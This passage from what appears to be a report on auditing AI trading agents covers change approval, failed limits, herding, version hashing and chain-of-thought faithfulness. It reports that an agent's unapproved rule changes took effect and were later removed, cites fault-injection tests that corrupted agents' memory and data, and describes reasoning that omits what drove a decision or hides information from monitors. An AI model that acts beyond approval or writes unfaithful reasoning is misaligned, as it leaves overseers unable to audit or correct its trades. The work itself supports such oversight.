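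From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, changes from the nightly review took effect without human approval. The agent made 56 of these changes, each within about two minutes of proposing it, and the software checks rejected none. The changes included 19 new rules. The operator later removed 11 of these rules, after a median of eight days, through a chat channel that still required human approval. In the largest case, the agent added the same exit rule to four strategies on 31 August, and the operator removed it from all four on 8 September.

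The 11 removals suggest that the operator was still reviewing the agent's changes, but only after they took effect. Eight days of trading real money under an unwanted rule could be expensive. Approving all 56 changes in advance would have required fewer than two decisions a day.

The study can't establish which regime was safer. It covers one system for seven and a half weeks, the operator is also the paper's first author, and the two regimes ran one after the other in different markets. Removing a rule doesn't prove it was wrong, and Zhang reports no returns. A fall in the account's value would have restored human approval automatically, but this safeguard was never used.

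Requiring approval for changes also doesn't catch changes that nobody proposes, such as when a vendor updates a hosted model or an agent stores a false belief in its memory. By the end of the study, the AllPath agent had written 141 general lessons and 73 notes on stocks and strategies, and only a software filter checked them before they entered its memory. A firm should require approval for new prompts, models, tools, data sources, markets and limits, and keep the hard limits in force for everything else. Changes that only tighten a limit can take effect immediately.

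### How well agents keep to declared limits

The most detailed evidence on rule-following comes from a company that sells trading agents. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,627 positions, mostly in cryptocurrencies, that four Hygentra agents closed between February and August 2026. For each position, the agent declared a stop in advance, which is the price at which it would accept a loss and exit.

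The agents kept 97.5% of their total losses within these stops, and the median losing trade closed exactly at its stop. People often accept a wider stop after a loss to try to win their money back, but no agent did. Losses also did not make the agents trade more often. The agents stayed within their limit of five open positions each in 23 of 24 runs.

These results reflect Hygentra's trading software at least as much as its AI. The model chose each stop, but separate software executed it. About 82% of the positions were simulated, so they avoided the poor prices that real orders can get in a fast market. Position sizes were missing from about 89% of the records, so the 97.5% figure adds up percentage losses rather than dollar losses, and a loss within a 1% stop could still be ruinous if the position were large enough.

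Following the limits also didn't make an agent profitable. One of the four lost an average of 0.043% per trade, and would still have lost 0.023% if every losing trade had closed exactly at its stop.

### Limits that fail quietly

The exceptions in the Hygentra data are more worrying than the averages. One agent reached seven open positions and stayed above its limit of five for 28 days. In August, during a move to new infrastructure, a configuration setting disabled stops and profit targets for 13 days, which included a sharp market rally. If the 30 trades affected by this outage are excluded, one agent's small overall gain becomes a loss.

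AllPath had similar failures. Four strategies remained marked as drafts for days, so the software never activated their stop-losses, although every screen displayed them normally. In another case, the broker's system returned a success message without an order number. The software recorded the orders as sent and used up five single-use rules, but no trades had taken place. The operator found this by reading the log. The agent discovered a position limit that could never apply, because someone had written it as 12 (meaning 12%) in a system that expected 0.12.

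In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) introduced such faults deliberately. They gave agents $5,000 each and replayed a month of prices for about 100 large Nasdaq stocks. One agent chose its own tools and steps, while another followed a fixed sequence. The researchers then corrupted one part of each agent's information at a time.

The fixed-sequence agent kept selling a stock because false data showed that it still held shares. It built up a short position while the market rose, and lost 61% of the account. Each short sale raised its reported cash balance, so a loss limit based on cash would not have stopped it. The other agent was given the opposite error, data that always showed a holding of zero, and kept buying. Its largest position rose from 39% of the portfolio to 63%, but its return improved from 7.8% to 9.8%, so a supervisor who watched only profits would not have noticed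 the problem.

False trades in the agents' memory did slower damage. They cut the flexible agent's return from 7.8% to 1.9%, but its largest fall from a peak was only 3.4%, which would trigger few loss limits. In another test, reversed instructions made the same agent trade 391 times instead of 47 and put almost all its money in one stock.

Yan and colleagues conclude that small faults can cause large losses "without triggering conventional safeguards". They showed this for the agents' own software but did not test hard limits at a broker. A ban on short selling would have prevented the 61% loss, and a 20% limit per stock the concentrated positions. Such limits help only if they use the broker's figures for holdings and total account value. A separate program should compare those figures with the limits every minute, confirm that the stops are active, and halt the agent if it can't get an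 answer from the broker.

### When many agents make the same trade

A firm can set every limit correctly and still take part in a crash, because its limits cover only its own orders. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a fake headline about an SEC investigation led each agent to sell its 300 shares, worth about $30,000, so no sale would have reached a $100,000 approval threshold. The price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek-style agents and in 92% of runs with 200. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started, because the sales were spread over four minutes and the pause compares the price with a five-minute average.

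In a larger test, loss limits on all 400 agents reduced these crashes from 100% of runs to 6%. The remaining crashes happened because the agents sold before any of them had lost money. Adding the freeze that follows a sharp price fall prevented those crashes too. Every agent in the simulation had these controls, but a real firm can't install them in its competitors' agents.

The 2026 paper *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* shows mathematically why a firm's own risk reports can miss the problem. An agent that sells a quarter of its full position in each losing period can have at most four such periods in a row, so its own run of losses is short. Across the market, however, the paper finds that more herding makes periods of stress last longer.

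Researchers still disagree about how much AI agents herd. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models and found that the models relied more on their private information than people did. The models followed their own signal 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for financial professionals, according to the summary in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Agents in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) kept prices closer to a stock's true value than people did, though their strategies varied less. By contrast, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that agents reproduce human biases, such as expecting recent price moves to continue.

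Agents can ignore the crowd and still make the same trade, because they read the same news and interpret it in the same way. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and true value, then measured how far the remainders moved together. If one agent's remainder has variance σ², the average correlation between agents is ρ, and there are N agents, then:

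variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In these tests, the variance for a single model was 0.021, and adding more models, however many, could not bring the average below 0.010. More capable models were more alike, and choosing models from different companies made no significant difference.

Similarity helped when the agents had accurate information, because together they moved prices towards the true value faster. When every agent read the same false commentary, pricing errors grew to five to seven times the baseline. This was a severe test, because the commentary was unanimous and specified which way to adjust the estimates. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) found a weaker effect in a game that rewards players for making the less popular choice. The choices of agents using frontier models had a correlation of about 0.24, compared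 with almost zero for the other agents, but the frontier-model agents herded less when all the players used frontier models.

Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, warned in 2023 that widespread reliance on one model or data source could cause a financial crisis. The economist Tyler Cowen replied that a growing number of models would bring more varied strategies, as Frazier (2024) recounts in *Selling Spirals*. Wang and Saxena's results give Cowen's argument limited support. A mix of three models still crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 agents. Giving the agents five different investor personalities cut that to 4%, but every run with 400 agents still crashed. Varying how often agents traded helped more, cutting crashes to 13% of runs with 400 agents, but the market still crashed in 97% of runs with 600.

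*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* notes that no experiment has yet tested whether agents herd more under market stress, when herding would matter most. Until there is better evidence, a firm can reduce its own contribution to a crash by requiring its agents to confirm market-moving news with a second, independent source and by spreading out their trading times. A broker can do more because it sees the orders of all its customers' agents. It could add up their sales in each stock and pause them when the total becomes large relative to normal volume, though agents at other brokers could still sell.

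## Recording which model version placed each trade

To explain an order from its trading agent, a firm needs the exact model version that placed it, and the version in use may have changed several times that week.

### What to save

The weights are the most obvious part of a version, but they often change the least. A firm may use the same weights for a year while its staff rewrite the prompt every few days, so a complete record covers everything in the table.

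| Component | What the firm saves | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The weight files or, for a hosted model, the vendor's full identifier | A reviewer tests a newer model with the same name |
| Fine-tuning (further training on the firm's own examples) | The resulting weights and the training examples | Nobody can tell whether the firm's training made the agent take more risk |
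| Prompt | The full text, including anything that software adds automatically | The missing sentence may be the one that led to the trade |
| Tools | The descriptions the model reads and the code behind them | Nobody notices that a price tool had switched to delayed prices |
| Retrieved documents | The text as the agent received it, with its source and arrival time | The publisher has since corrected or deleted the article |
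| Memory | Its contents at the time of the order and the date of each entry | A reviewer can't find the false belief that led to the purchase |
| Sampling settings | The settings that control how randomly the model picks its words | A reviewer tests the model with more or less randomness than it had |
| Code and runtime | The surrounding software, its libraries, the number format and the hardware | A fault in the order software looks like a bad decision by the model |

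Retrieved documents and memory can change with every order. If they counted towards the version number, almost every trade would have its own version, and the number would be useless for finding trades made under the same instructions. The firm should instead save the documents and memory in each order's decision record. The version still covers the rules for finding documents and writing to memory.

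The archive should record changes to an agent's data sources as well as its trading logic, because an agent that reads a different vendor's headlines may make different trades. Regulators' definitions of an important change are a poor guide to what to record. FINRA's *Proposed Rule Change to Require Registration as Securities Traders of Associated Persons* (2016) generally counts a code change as significant if it affects the logic of the trading strategy. Switching to a different benchmark index usually counts, but switching data vendors doesn't. ESMA's briefing lists a new data feed as an example of a material change. FINRA's narrower definition made sense for deciding which employees must register.

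### Two Sigma's secret parameter changes

Some of the most important parts of a model can sit outside its code. Jian Wu worked at the investment firm Two Sigma from 2018 to 2023 and built models that forecast the performance of securities. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu secretly changed at least 14 of these models between November 2021 and August 2023. The SEC alleges that he told the firm the models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, and that he received millions of dollars in extra pay as a result.

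The changes also caused Two Sigma's funds to buy and sell securities in amounts and at times the firm did not intend. The SEC puts the harm to certain clients at $165 million or more, which Two Sigma repaid. In September 2025, the SEC charged Wu with fraud and federal prosecutors brought criminal charges. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive at the time, according to the law firm Foley's article *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025).

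The SEC had already settled with Two Sigma itself in January 2025. Staff had warned that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of parameters for some of the firm's trading models. The SEC said Two Sigma took four years to fix the problem, and the firm agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, as reported in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025).

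Wu disputed this account in a December 2023 filing, blaming any loss on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and saying that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. A complete log of changes would help settle the dispute by showing how often other researchers changed their models and whether anyone approved the changes.

An archive that holds only code does not record changes made in a parameter database. An AI agent's prompt and settings are often stored somewhere similar, such as a web page where one employee can edit them in seconds. The firm should have the database itself record every edit, with the old value, the new value, the time and the employee's login. The agent should keep using the old version until a second person approves the new one. Someone also has to read the log. Comparing live settings with the last approved ones every day should reveal an unauthorised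 change by the next morning, instead of after 21 months.

### Tying an order to its version with a hash

A name such as "trader-v12" is weak evidence of which model version placed a trade, because an employee can edit the files and keep the name. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file's contents, is much more reliable. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to create a second file with a matching hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-line prompt or 140 gigabytes of weights.

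To identify a whole version, the firm hashes each component and lists the hashes in a file called a manifest. It then hashes the manifest and uses that hash as the version's identifier. If an employee edits the prompt, the prompt's hash changes, which changes the manifest and therefore the identifier. The order system attaches the current identifier to every order and saves it in the decision record.

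Suppose after the loss on Day 9 of the fictional Nvidia trade, an employee adds a line to the archived prompt telling the agent to confirm every headline with a second source. The edited prompt no longer matches the identifier on the Day 5 order, so a reviewer can see that one of them has changed. The employee could also try to replace the identifier, so each decision record can include the hash of the record before it. Changing the Day 5 record then breaks its link to the next one, and repairing that link breaks the one after it.

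An administrator who controls the whole archive could still recalculate every hash from Day 5 onwards. The firm can guard against this by sending the latest hash each evening to someone outside its control, such as its auditor or a timestamping service. The outsider learns nothing about the trading strategy but can later confirm that the firm has not altered the archived records. If researchers find a weakness in the hash function, the firm should promptly hash the archive again with a stronger one.

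A hash can show that a record hasn't changed since the firm created it, but not that the record was accurate. If the order system copies the identifier from a list of planned updates, and one computer missed the update, that computer's trades will be recorded under the wrong version and the hash will still match. The software should calculate the hash from the files each computer has loaded. The agent must not be able to write the record. Ren and colleagues class any record that an agent can rewrite as self-reporting, however detailed it is.

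### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after one of its servers missed an update. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the problem to 2003, when Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg in the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones, but left the code on its servers. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

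In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it could no longer detect when to stop. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with unintended long positions of roughly $3.5 billion and short positions of roughly $3.15 billion.

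Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made it much worse, because the old code on those servers also responded to the flag by starting Power Peg. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

The SEC found that a simple double-check of the update could have prevented the disaster. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Hashes could have automated the check. Each server would have reported the hash of the code it had loaded, and the order system would have rejected orders from the server whose hash didn't match. A firm that runs eight copies of a trading agent needs the same check, because an employee can just as easily update the prompt on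 only seven.

The failed repair also shows why a firm should save the whole version. Staff went back to the old code but kept sending it orders that used the flag's new meaning, a combination nobody had tested. To return safely to an earlier version, a firm must restore its code, settings and input format together. But even a perfect archive wouldn't have stopped the trades. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to any control that could block orders.

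### Saving at fixed intervals or at every change

The simplest way to archive versions is to save a snapshot of the agent on a schedule, such as every Friday evening. This method misses any version that is introduced and replaced between two snapshots. If version changes occur at random times, a firm can estimate how many trades were placed by unsaved versions.

Let r be the average number of changes per week and T the number of weeks between snapshots. Assume that trades are spread evenly over time and that every change creates a version the firm has not used before. For a trade at time t after the last snapshot, the archive contains the right version in either of two cases:

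- Nothing changed between the last snapshot and the trade, which has a probability of e^(−rt).
- Nothing changed between the trade and the next snapshot, which has a probability of e^(−r(T−t)).

Adding these probabilities counts some trades twice, namely those for which nothing changed between the two snapshots. The probability of that, e^(−rT), therefore has to come off the total. Averaging the result over every possible time of the trade gives:

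share of trades with an archived version = 2(1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT) − e^(−rT)

The table applies the formula to weekly snapshots and to daily snapshots in a five-day trading week. The last column shows how often the firm can be sure which version made a trade if its orders carry no identifier, which is possible only when the snapshots before and after the trade match.

| Changes per week | Version archived, weekly snapshots | Version archived, daily snapshots | Version certain from weekly snapshots alone |
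|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 37% |
| 2 | 73% | 98% | 14% |
| 5 | 39% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 20% | 73% | Below 0.01% |

At one change a week, even at 90%, the firm would have the right version in its archive for more than half of all trades but wouldn't know which of two versions it was. An identifier on every order solves this problem, but the firm still can't recover a version it never saved.

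The missing versions are also likely to be the ones that matter most. The trading week has 32.5 hours, so if an employee introduces a faulty prompt and removes it an hour later, a weekly snapshot has only about a 3% chance of catching it. Changes also tend to cluster. Staff may rewrite a prompt five times on an afternoon when the agent is losing money, then leave it alone for a month. Clustering can raise the average share of trades with an archived version while leaving gaps on the days likely to lead to lawsuits.

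Saving a version at every change avoids these gaps, as long as the order system refuses orders from any version not yet in the archive. A daily snapshot is still a useful check. If its hash differs from that of the latest archived version, somebody has changed the agent without recording it.

### Storage costs

Storage costs too little to justify saving versions less often. A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes 140 gigabytes. Saving 250 full copies, about one for each trading day of the year, takes 35 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, that costs $700 a month.

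Most firms could spend far less. Many fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without changing the original weights. One copy of the original model and 250 adapters of 200 megabytes each take 190 gigabytes, which would cost about $4 a month to store. A firm that retrains all the weights needs to store a full copy each time. But most changes affect only the prompt or settings, so the new manifest can point to weights already in the archive, and the new version adds a few kilobytes.

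The agent's inputs can easily take more storage than its model versions. If an agent places 20,000 orders a day and reads 200 kilobytes of text for each, its decision records grow by 4 gigabytes a day, or about a terabyte a year. Saving each news article once and referring to it by its hash reduces this total. The archive may also contain material nonpublic information and clients' data, which is a bigger concern than the cost, so the firm must restrict who can open it. Even with complete records, an archived model may not make the same decision again.

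### Hosted models

A firm that uses a hosted model can save its own prompt, tools and code, but it has no weights to hash. It can identify the model, the most important part of the version, only by the name the vendor supplies.

A pinned version name is more useful in a trade record than an alias. The vendor ties a pinned name, which often includes a date, to one particular model, but can later point an alias, which is more general, to a newer model. Even developers can find aliases confusing. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asked whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" would still work after the dated version shut down, and which model it would then use. If an agent used the alias, its order records could show the same model name before and after a complete change of weights.

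Pinned versions don't last long either. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November. OpenAI notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation, and its standard service stops accepting requests for a model on the shutdown date. Its notice periods vary. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records six months' notice in July 2026 for a group of audio models, while an email from earlier that year, quoted in *Deprecation notice*, announced shutdowns over the next three to six months.

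Google's *Gemini deprecations* describes a model as "completely turned off" after its shutdown. Preview versions, which vendors release for early testing, can disappear especially quickly. For example, Google set 5 October 2026 as the shutdown date for a preview agent with May 2026 in its name. A firm should not let a preview version place real orders if it may need to explain those orders a year later.

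US brokers must keep order records for three years, but an AI model can be retired well before then. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1, dated 5 August 2025, exactly a year later. It promises only that it will not retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027. If an investor complains two years after a trade, the firm may still have all the text the agent read but be unable to run the model.

Old requests can stop working even while the model remains available. In October 2026, Anthropic released a version of its programming interface that rejects temperature and two other sampling settings. To rerun a saved request that includes those settings, a firm would have to remove them or use an earlier version of the interface. The firm should therefore record the interface version with each order, along with the cloud platform it used. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's services set their own retirement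 dates for Claude models, so a model that is gone from one platform may still run on another.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes that model, retired in January 2026, as the first to go through the company's full retirement process. The promise is valuable because someone could in principle run an old version again, but it gives a trading firm no right to do so. Anthropic says only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

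A vendor can also change a hosted model without notice long before retiring it. Ren and colleagues found that research on operational failures focuses on deliberate attacks and largely neglects vendor updates. Vendors' descriptions of their models are not always reliable, either. In one study they survey, six models from 2026 had knowledge cutoffs three to six months earlier than their vendors stated.

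A firm can check for silent updates by running the model many times on each of the same invented trading cases every morning. If the model normally buys in about 50 of 100 runs of one case and suddenly buys in 80, the change is very unlikely to be due to chance. The firm can then stop the agent and contact the vendor. The test can't bring the old version back, and it may miss an update that affects only unusual situations.

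Contract terms can give the firm more protection. It should ask for:

- an identifier in every response that changes whenever the vendor changes the weights, hidden instructions or filters;
- advance notice of those changes, with the exact time of each;
- a minimum lifetime for each pinned version;
- a way to run saved inputs on a retired version;
- a duty to preserve the weights and logs if the firm reports a lawsuit.

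Another option is escrow, in which the vendor gives a copy of the weights to an independent party that releases it under agreed conditions, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. Software buyers have long used escrow for source code, but it is much harder to obtain for a leading AI model because the weights are among the vendor's most valuable assets and a leak would be irreversible. A promise to run old inputs on request is more realistic because the weights never leave the vendor, though small firms on standard terms may not get either arrangement.

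Such a firm can avoid the problem by choosing an open-weight model and keeping its own copy, even if a hosted model would trade somewhat better. A firm that uses a hosted model should respond to a retirement notice by rerunning the model on its largest and most disputed past trades and saving the results before the model becomes unavailable.

### The complete decision record

Explaining a trade takes more than knowing which model version placed it. The table lists Ren and colleagues' ten kinds of evidence, which they call signals, from most to least common in the studies they surveyed. The examples come from the fictional Nvidia trade.

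| Signal | Example |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | The agent's claim that an upgrade meant the shares would rise |
| Time-stamped inputs | The altered headline, its source and its arrival time |
| Model version and configuration | The model and prompt behind the Day 5 order |
| Messages between agents | An analyst agent telling a trading agent about the upgrade |
| Evaluation over time | How often the agent's past confident predictions came true |
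| State and memory | When the belief about Nvidia entered the agent's memory and which orders used it |
| Order linked to intent | The proposal and limit check behind the Day 5 order |
| Human intervention | The approval that released the order |
| External records | The broker's report of the shares actually bought |
| Identical-input replay | The Day 5 decision, run again with and without the headline |

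Five of these signals make up the survey's reconstruction test: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model version and configuration, and human intervention. Together, they should let a reviewer work out what information the agent had, its stated purpose, and who allowed it to act.

No study in the survey records all five items, and the most any study records is three. The Alpha Arena contest and NextFund, a platform for tracking AI-run portfolios, both keep inputs, reasoning and order links. FinAbstain, a forecasting system that can decline to answer, keeps inputs, reasoning and referrals to a person. A design called Authority-Inference Separation keeps order links, approvals and the version of the firm's trading policy. Its records could prove that someone authorised an order, but not what the model had read or how it reasoned.

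These results are provisional because one person classified the studies, often from summaries. Many of the studies tested how well agents trade and were not designed to support an audit, and trading firms may keep better records than researchers do. Even so, the survey probably overstates how well researchers record versions, because a study could count as recording the model version if it compared models with different training cutoffs. That comparison would not identify the version behind a particular order.

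Ren and colleagues show what a complete decision record would contain for the Day 5 order. It begins with the headline and the belief that the agent stored on Day 1, then gives the model version, prompt and sampling settings in use on Day 5. The agent's stated reason comes next and is the only entry that depends on the agent's own word. The record then lists the agent's proposal to buy 1,000 shares, a check against a 3,000-share limit and the desk head's approval. The broker's confirmation shows that only 800 shares traded, which explains why the agent's total was 200 shares too high. The last entry is a replay.

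The links between these entries are as important as the entries. A reviewer can follow them back from the Day 5 order to the stored belief and the false headline, then forward to every other order that used the belief. In the fictional case, the reviewer finds the Day 3 purchase and clears an unrelated bond trade on Day 4. Without the links, the firm might have to treat every trade since Day 1 as suspect.

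The firm needs these records for profitable trades too. The survey covers one set of attacks on trading agents in which the median loss from a successful attack was zero, so a firm that kept full records only for losing trades would miss many decisions that an attacker had altered.

A firm can test its archive before anyone sues. Every few months, it can pick 20 past orders at random and ask someone who has never worked on the agent to reconstruct them from the records alone. If that person can't find the prompt for three of the orders, the firm can fix the gap while its staff still remember what they changed.

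## Re-running an archived model to explain a past trade

If a firm has archived the model version and inputs behind an order, it can run the decision again. Suppose an agent bought 2,000 shares of a food company two days before another company made a takeover bid for it. Shortly before the order, the agent had read a strong earnings report and an email in which an employee mentioned the coming bid. The agent gave the earnings report as its reason, but an investor says the agent bought the shares because of the email. The firm can offer three kinds of explanation.

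| Explanation | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Original rationale: the reason the agent wrote when it placed the order | What the agent told its supervisors at the time | Whether that reason led to the order |
| Later account: the archived model's answer when someone asks why it bought | Possible reasons for the firm to check | What happened during the original decision |
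| Replay test: repeated runs of the decision with one input changed | How much that input changes the model's decisions | Why the one past run ended as it did |

The archived model's later account is the weakest of these, however convincing it sounds. The model has no memory of the order, so it works only from the stored record and writes a reason that fits. Its answer can also depend on how someone phrases the question, as models' answers did in Shkolnikov's experiments on concealment.

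A log showing that the agent opened the email doesn't prove that the email changed the trade either. Ren and colleagues survey an attack on trading agents in which 69% of fake news items reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade.

### Whether written reasons match what drove the decision

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers often test this text by planting a hint in a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

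Newer models vary widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges what influenced an answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint. When a model changed its answer after a hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7% of cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A firm that archives only the agent's final explanation may therefore discard the part of the record more likely to mention what influenced a trade.

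These percentages are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead. A reviewer who searches the food-company rationale for "email" could be misled in the same way.

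The closest experiment to the disputed email is in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on questions accompanied by text, such as an email chain or Slack messages, that revealed the user's preferences. The text was either in the user's message or returned by a software tool, as when an agent fetches an email. For answers that followed the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to follow it.

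All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the same text came from a tool. The gap was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw messages than when a summary stated it. An email that an agent fetches itself is both tool output and a raw message, so both problems apply.

Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and user messages for only seven models, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably narrow it. The preferences concerned matters such as politics and ethics, so the percentages may not carry over to trading. Still, an agent's failure to mention a fetched email in its reasoning is poor evidence that the email had no effect.

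*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's written reasoning can mislead. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. It may need to write the text to reach its answer, even though the words do not reflect the calculation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. Each problem needs a different test.

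*Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes one such test, which replaces a step in the agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and runs the agent again from that point. If the food-company agent wrote "earnings beat forecasts", a reviewer could change this to "earnings missed forecasts". If the agent still bought the shares, that step probably didn't drive the purchase.

The newest commercial models do not clearly solve the problem. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, compared with earlier models. The model can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI says its concerns come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary text. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in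 its internal tests, but less of it in more powerful models. Mayne and colleagues, whom Davies and Bearman cite, evaluated 18 frontier models and concluded that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour.

Explanations from models trained specifically for trading call for extra caution. Ren and colleagues describe models such as Trading-R1 that learn from trading rewards to write investment theses. They argue that because the reward shapes the reasoning text as well as the trade, the text is not a record of how the model decided.

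There is less evidence on the explanations models give after making a decision in finance. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, tested four small open-weight models on predicting bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of professional licences. They asked each model whether a given input, such as a financial ratio, would raise, lower or barely affect its prediction. They compared the answers with SHAP values, which estimate each input's effect by varying the inputs and measuring how the prediction changes.

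Across the three tasks, the models' answers matched the measured effects 25% to 57% of the time on average, while random guessing would score 33%. Also asking for a brief explanation helped only modestly. AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models relied on what an input's name implied. For example, a model might answer that anything called "profit" makes bankruptcy less likely, regardless of how that input affects its own predictions. The models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters and answered general questions about inputs, so stronger models may give better accounts of a specific trade. A firm should test a model's accounts before relying on them.

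### Why identical inputs can lead to different decisions

The most familiar cause is sampling. A model gives every possible next word a score, and software uses these scores to pick a word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the decision comes down to one word, "buy" or "hold", then:

probability of "buy" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g ÷ T))

Here g is the score for "buy" minus the score for "hold", and T is the temperature. If g is 0.49, the agent buys 62% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73% at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the word with the higher score, so the agent would buy every time.

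A replay at the wrong temperature can therefore badly distort the effect of an input. Suppose removing the email lowers the chance of a purchase from 62% to 11% at the original temperature of 1. At zero, the same removal would take the model from always buying to never buying. If removing another document lowers the chance from 62% to 55% at the original temperature, that removal would appear to have no effect at zero, because "buy" would still have the higher score.

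Even at temperature zero, the output can vary. Computers round their results, so the order of the steps can change the answer. A computer that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 can get 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two numbers it adds first. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the steps. A tiny difference can tip a close choice between two words, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ.

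The answer to a request that runs alone can vary too. Servers often save their work on the opening part of a prompt and reuse it when the same text appears again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how this reuse can change the answer. It also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

Hardware also matters, particularly for close decisions, which firms are most likely to argue about. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several types of AI chip and found that these numerical variations barely affected words with a probability near 0 or 1, but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that buys 62% of the time falls into that range.

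Changes outside the model can matter more than any of this. For example, a price tool may return today's price instead of the price on the day of the order.

Each cause has a partial fix. A firm can repeat the sampling if it saves the random seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of random choices. Special software can keep the calculations the same whatever the batch size, but it is slow. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that had to be processed this way cut the whole batch's output by 56%. That slowdown might be unacceptable in live trading, but it matters little for a few hundred replays overnight. The firm can also use the original type of chip, switch off the reuse of saved work, and have its tools return stored responses.

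A firm has fewer of these options with a hosted model. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI has offered a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" that helps customers notice server changes, but warns that identical requests may still produce slightly different outputs.

Replays need some randomness if the firm wants to learn how often the agent would buy. If the seed and every calculation stay the same, 100 replays all produce the same result, so the firm has to use a different seed for each run.

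### How often financial agents repeat themselves

For *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran AI agents repeatedly on identical inputs. The original study covered 4,705 runs on three invented tasks with 50 cases each. Agents decided whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate a suspicious transaction; whether to approve, reject or modify a portfolio trade; and how to handle an error in financial data.

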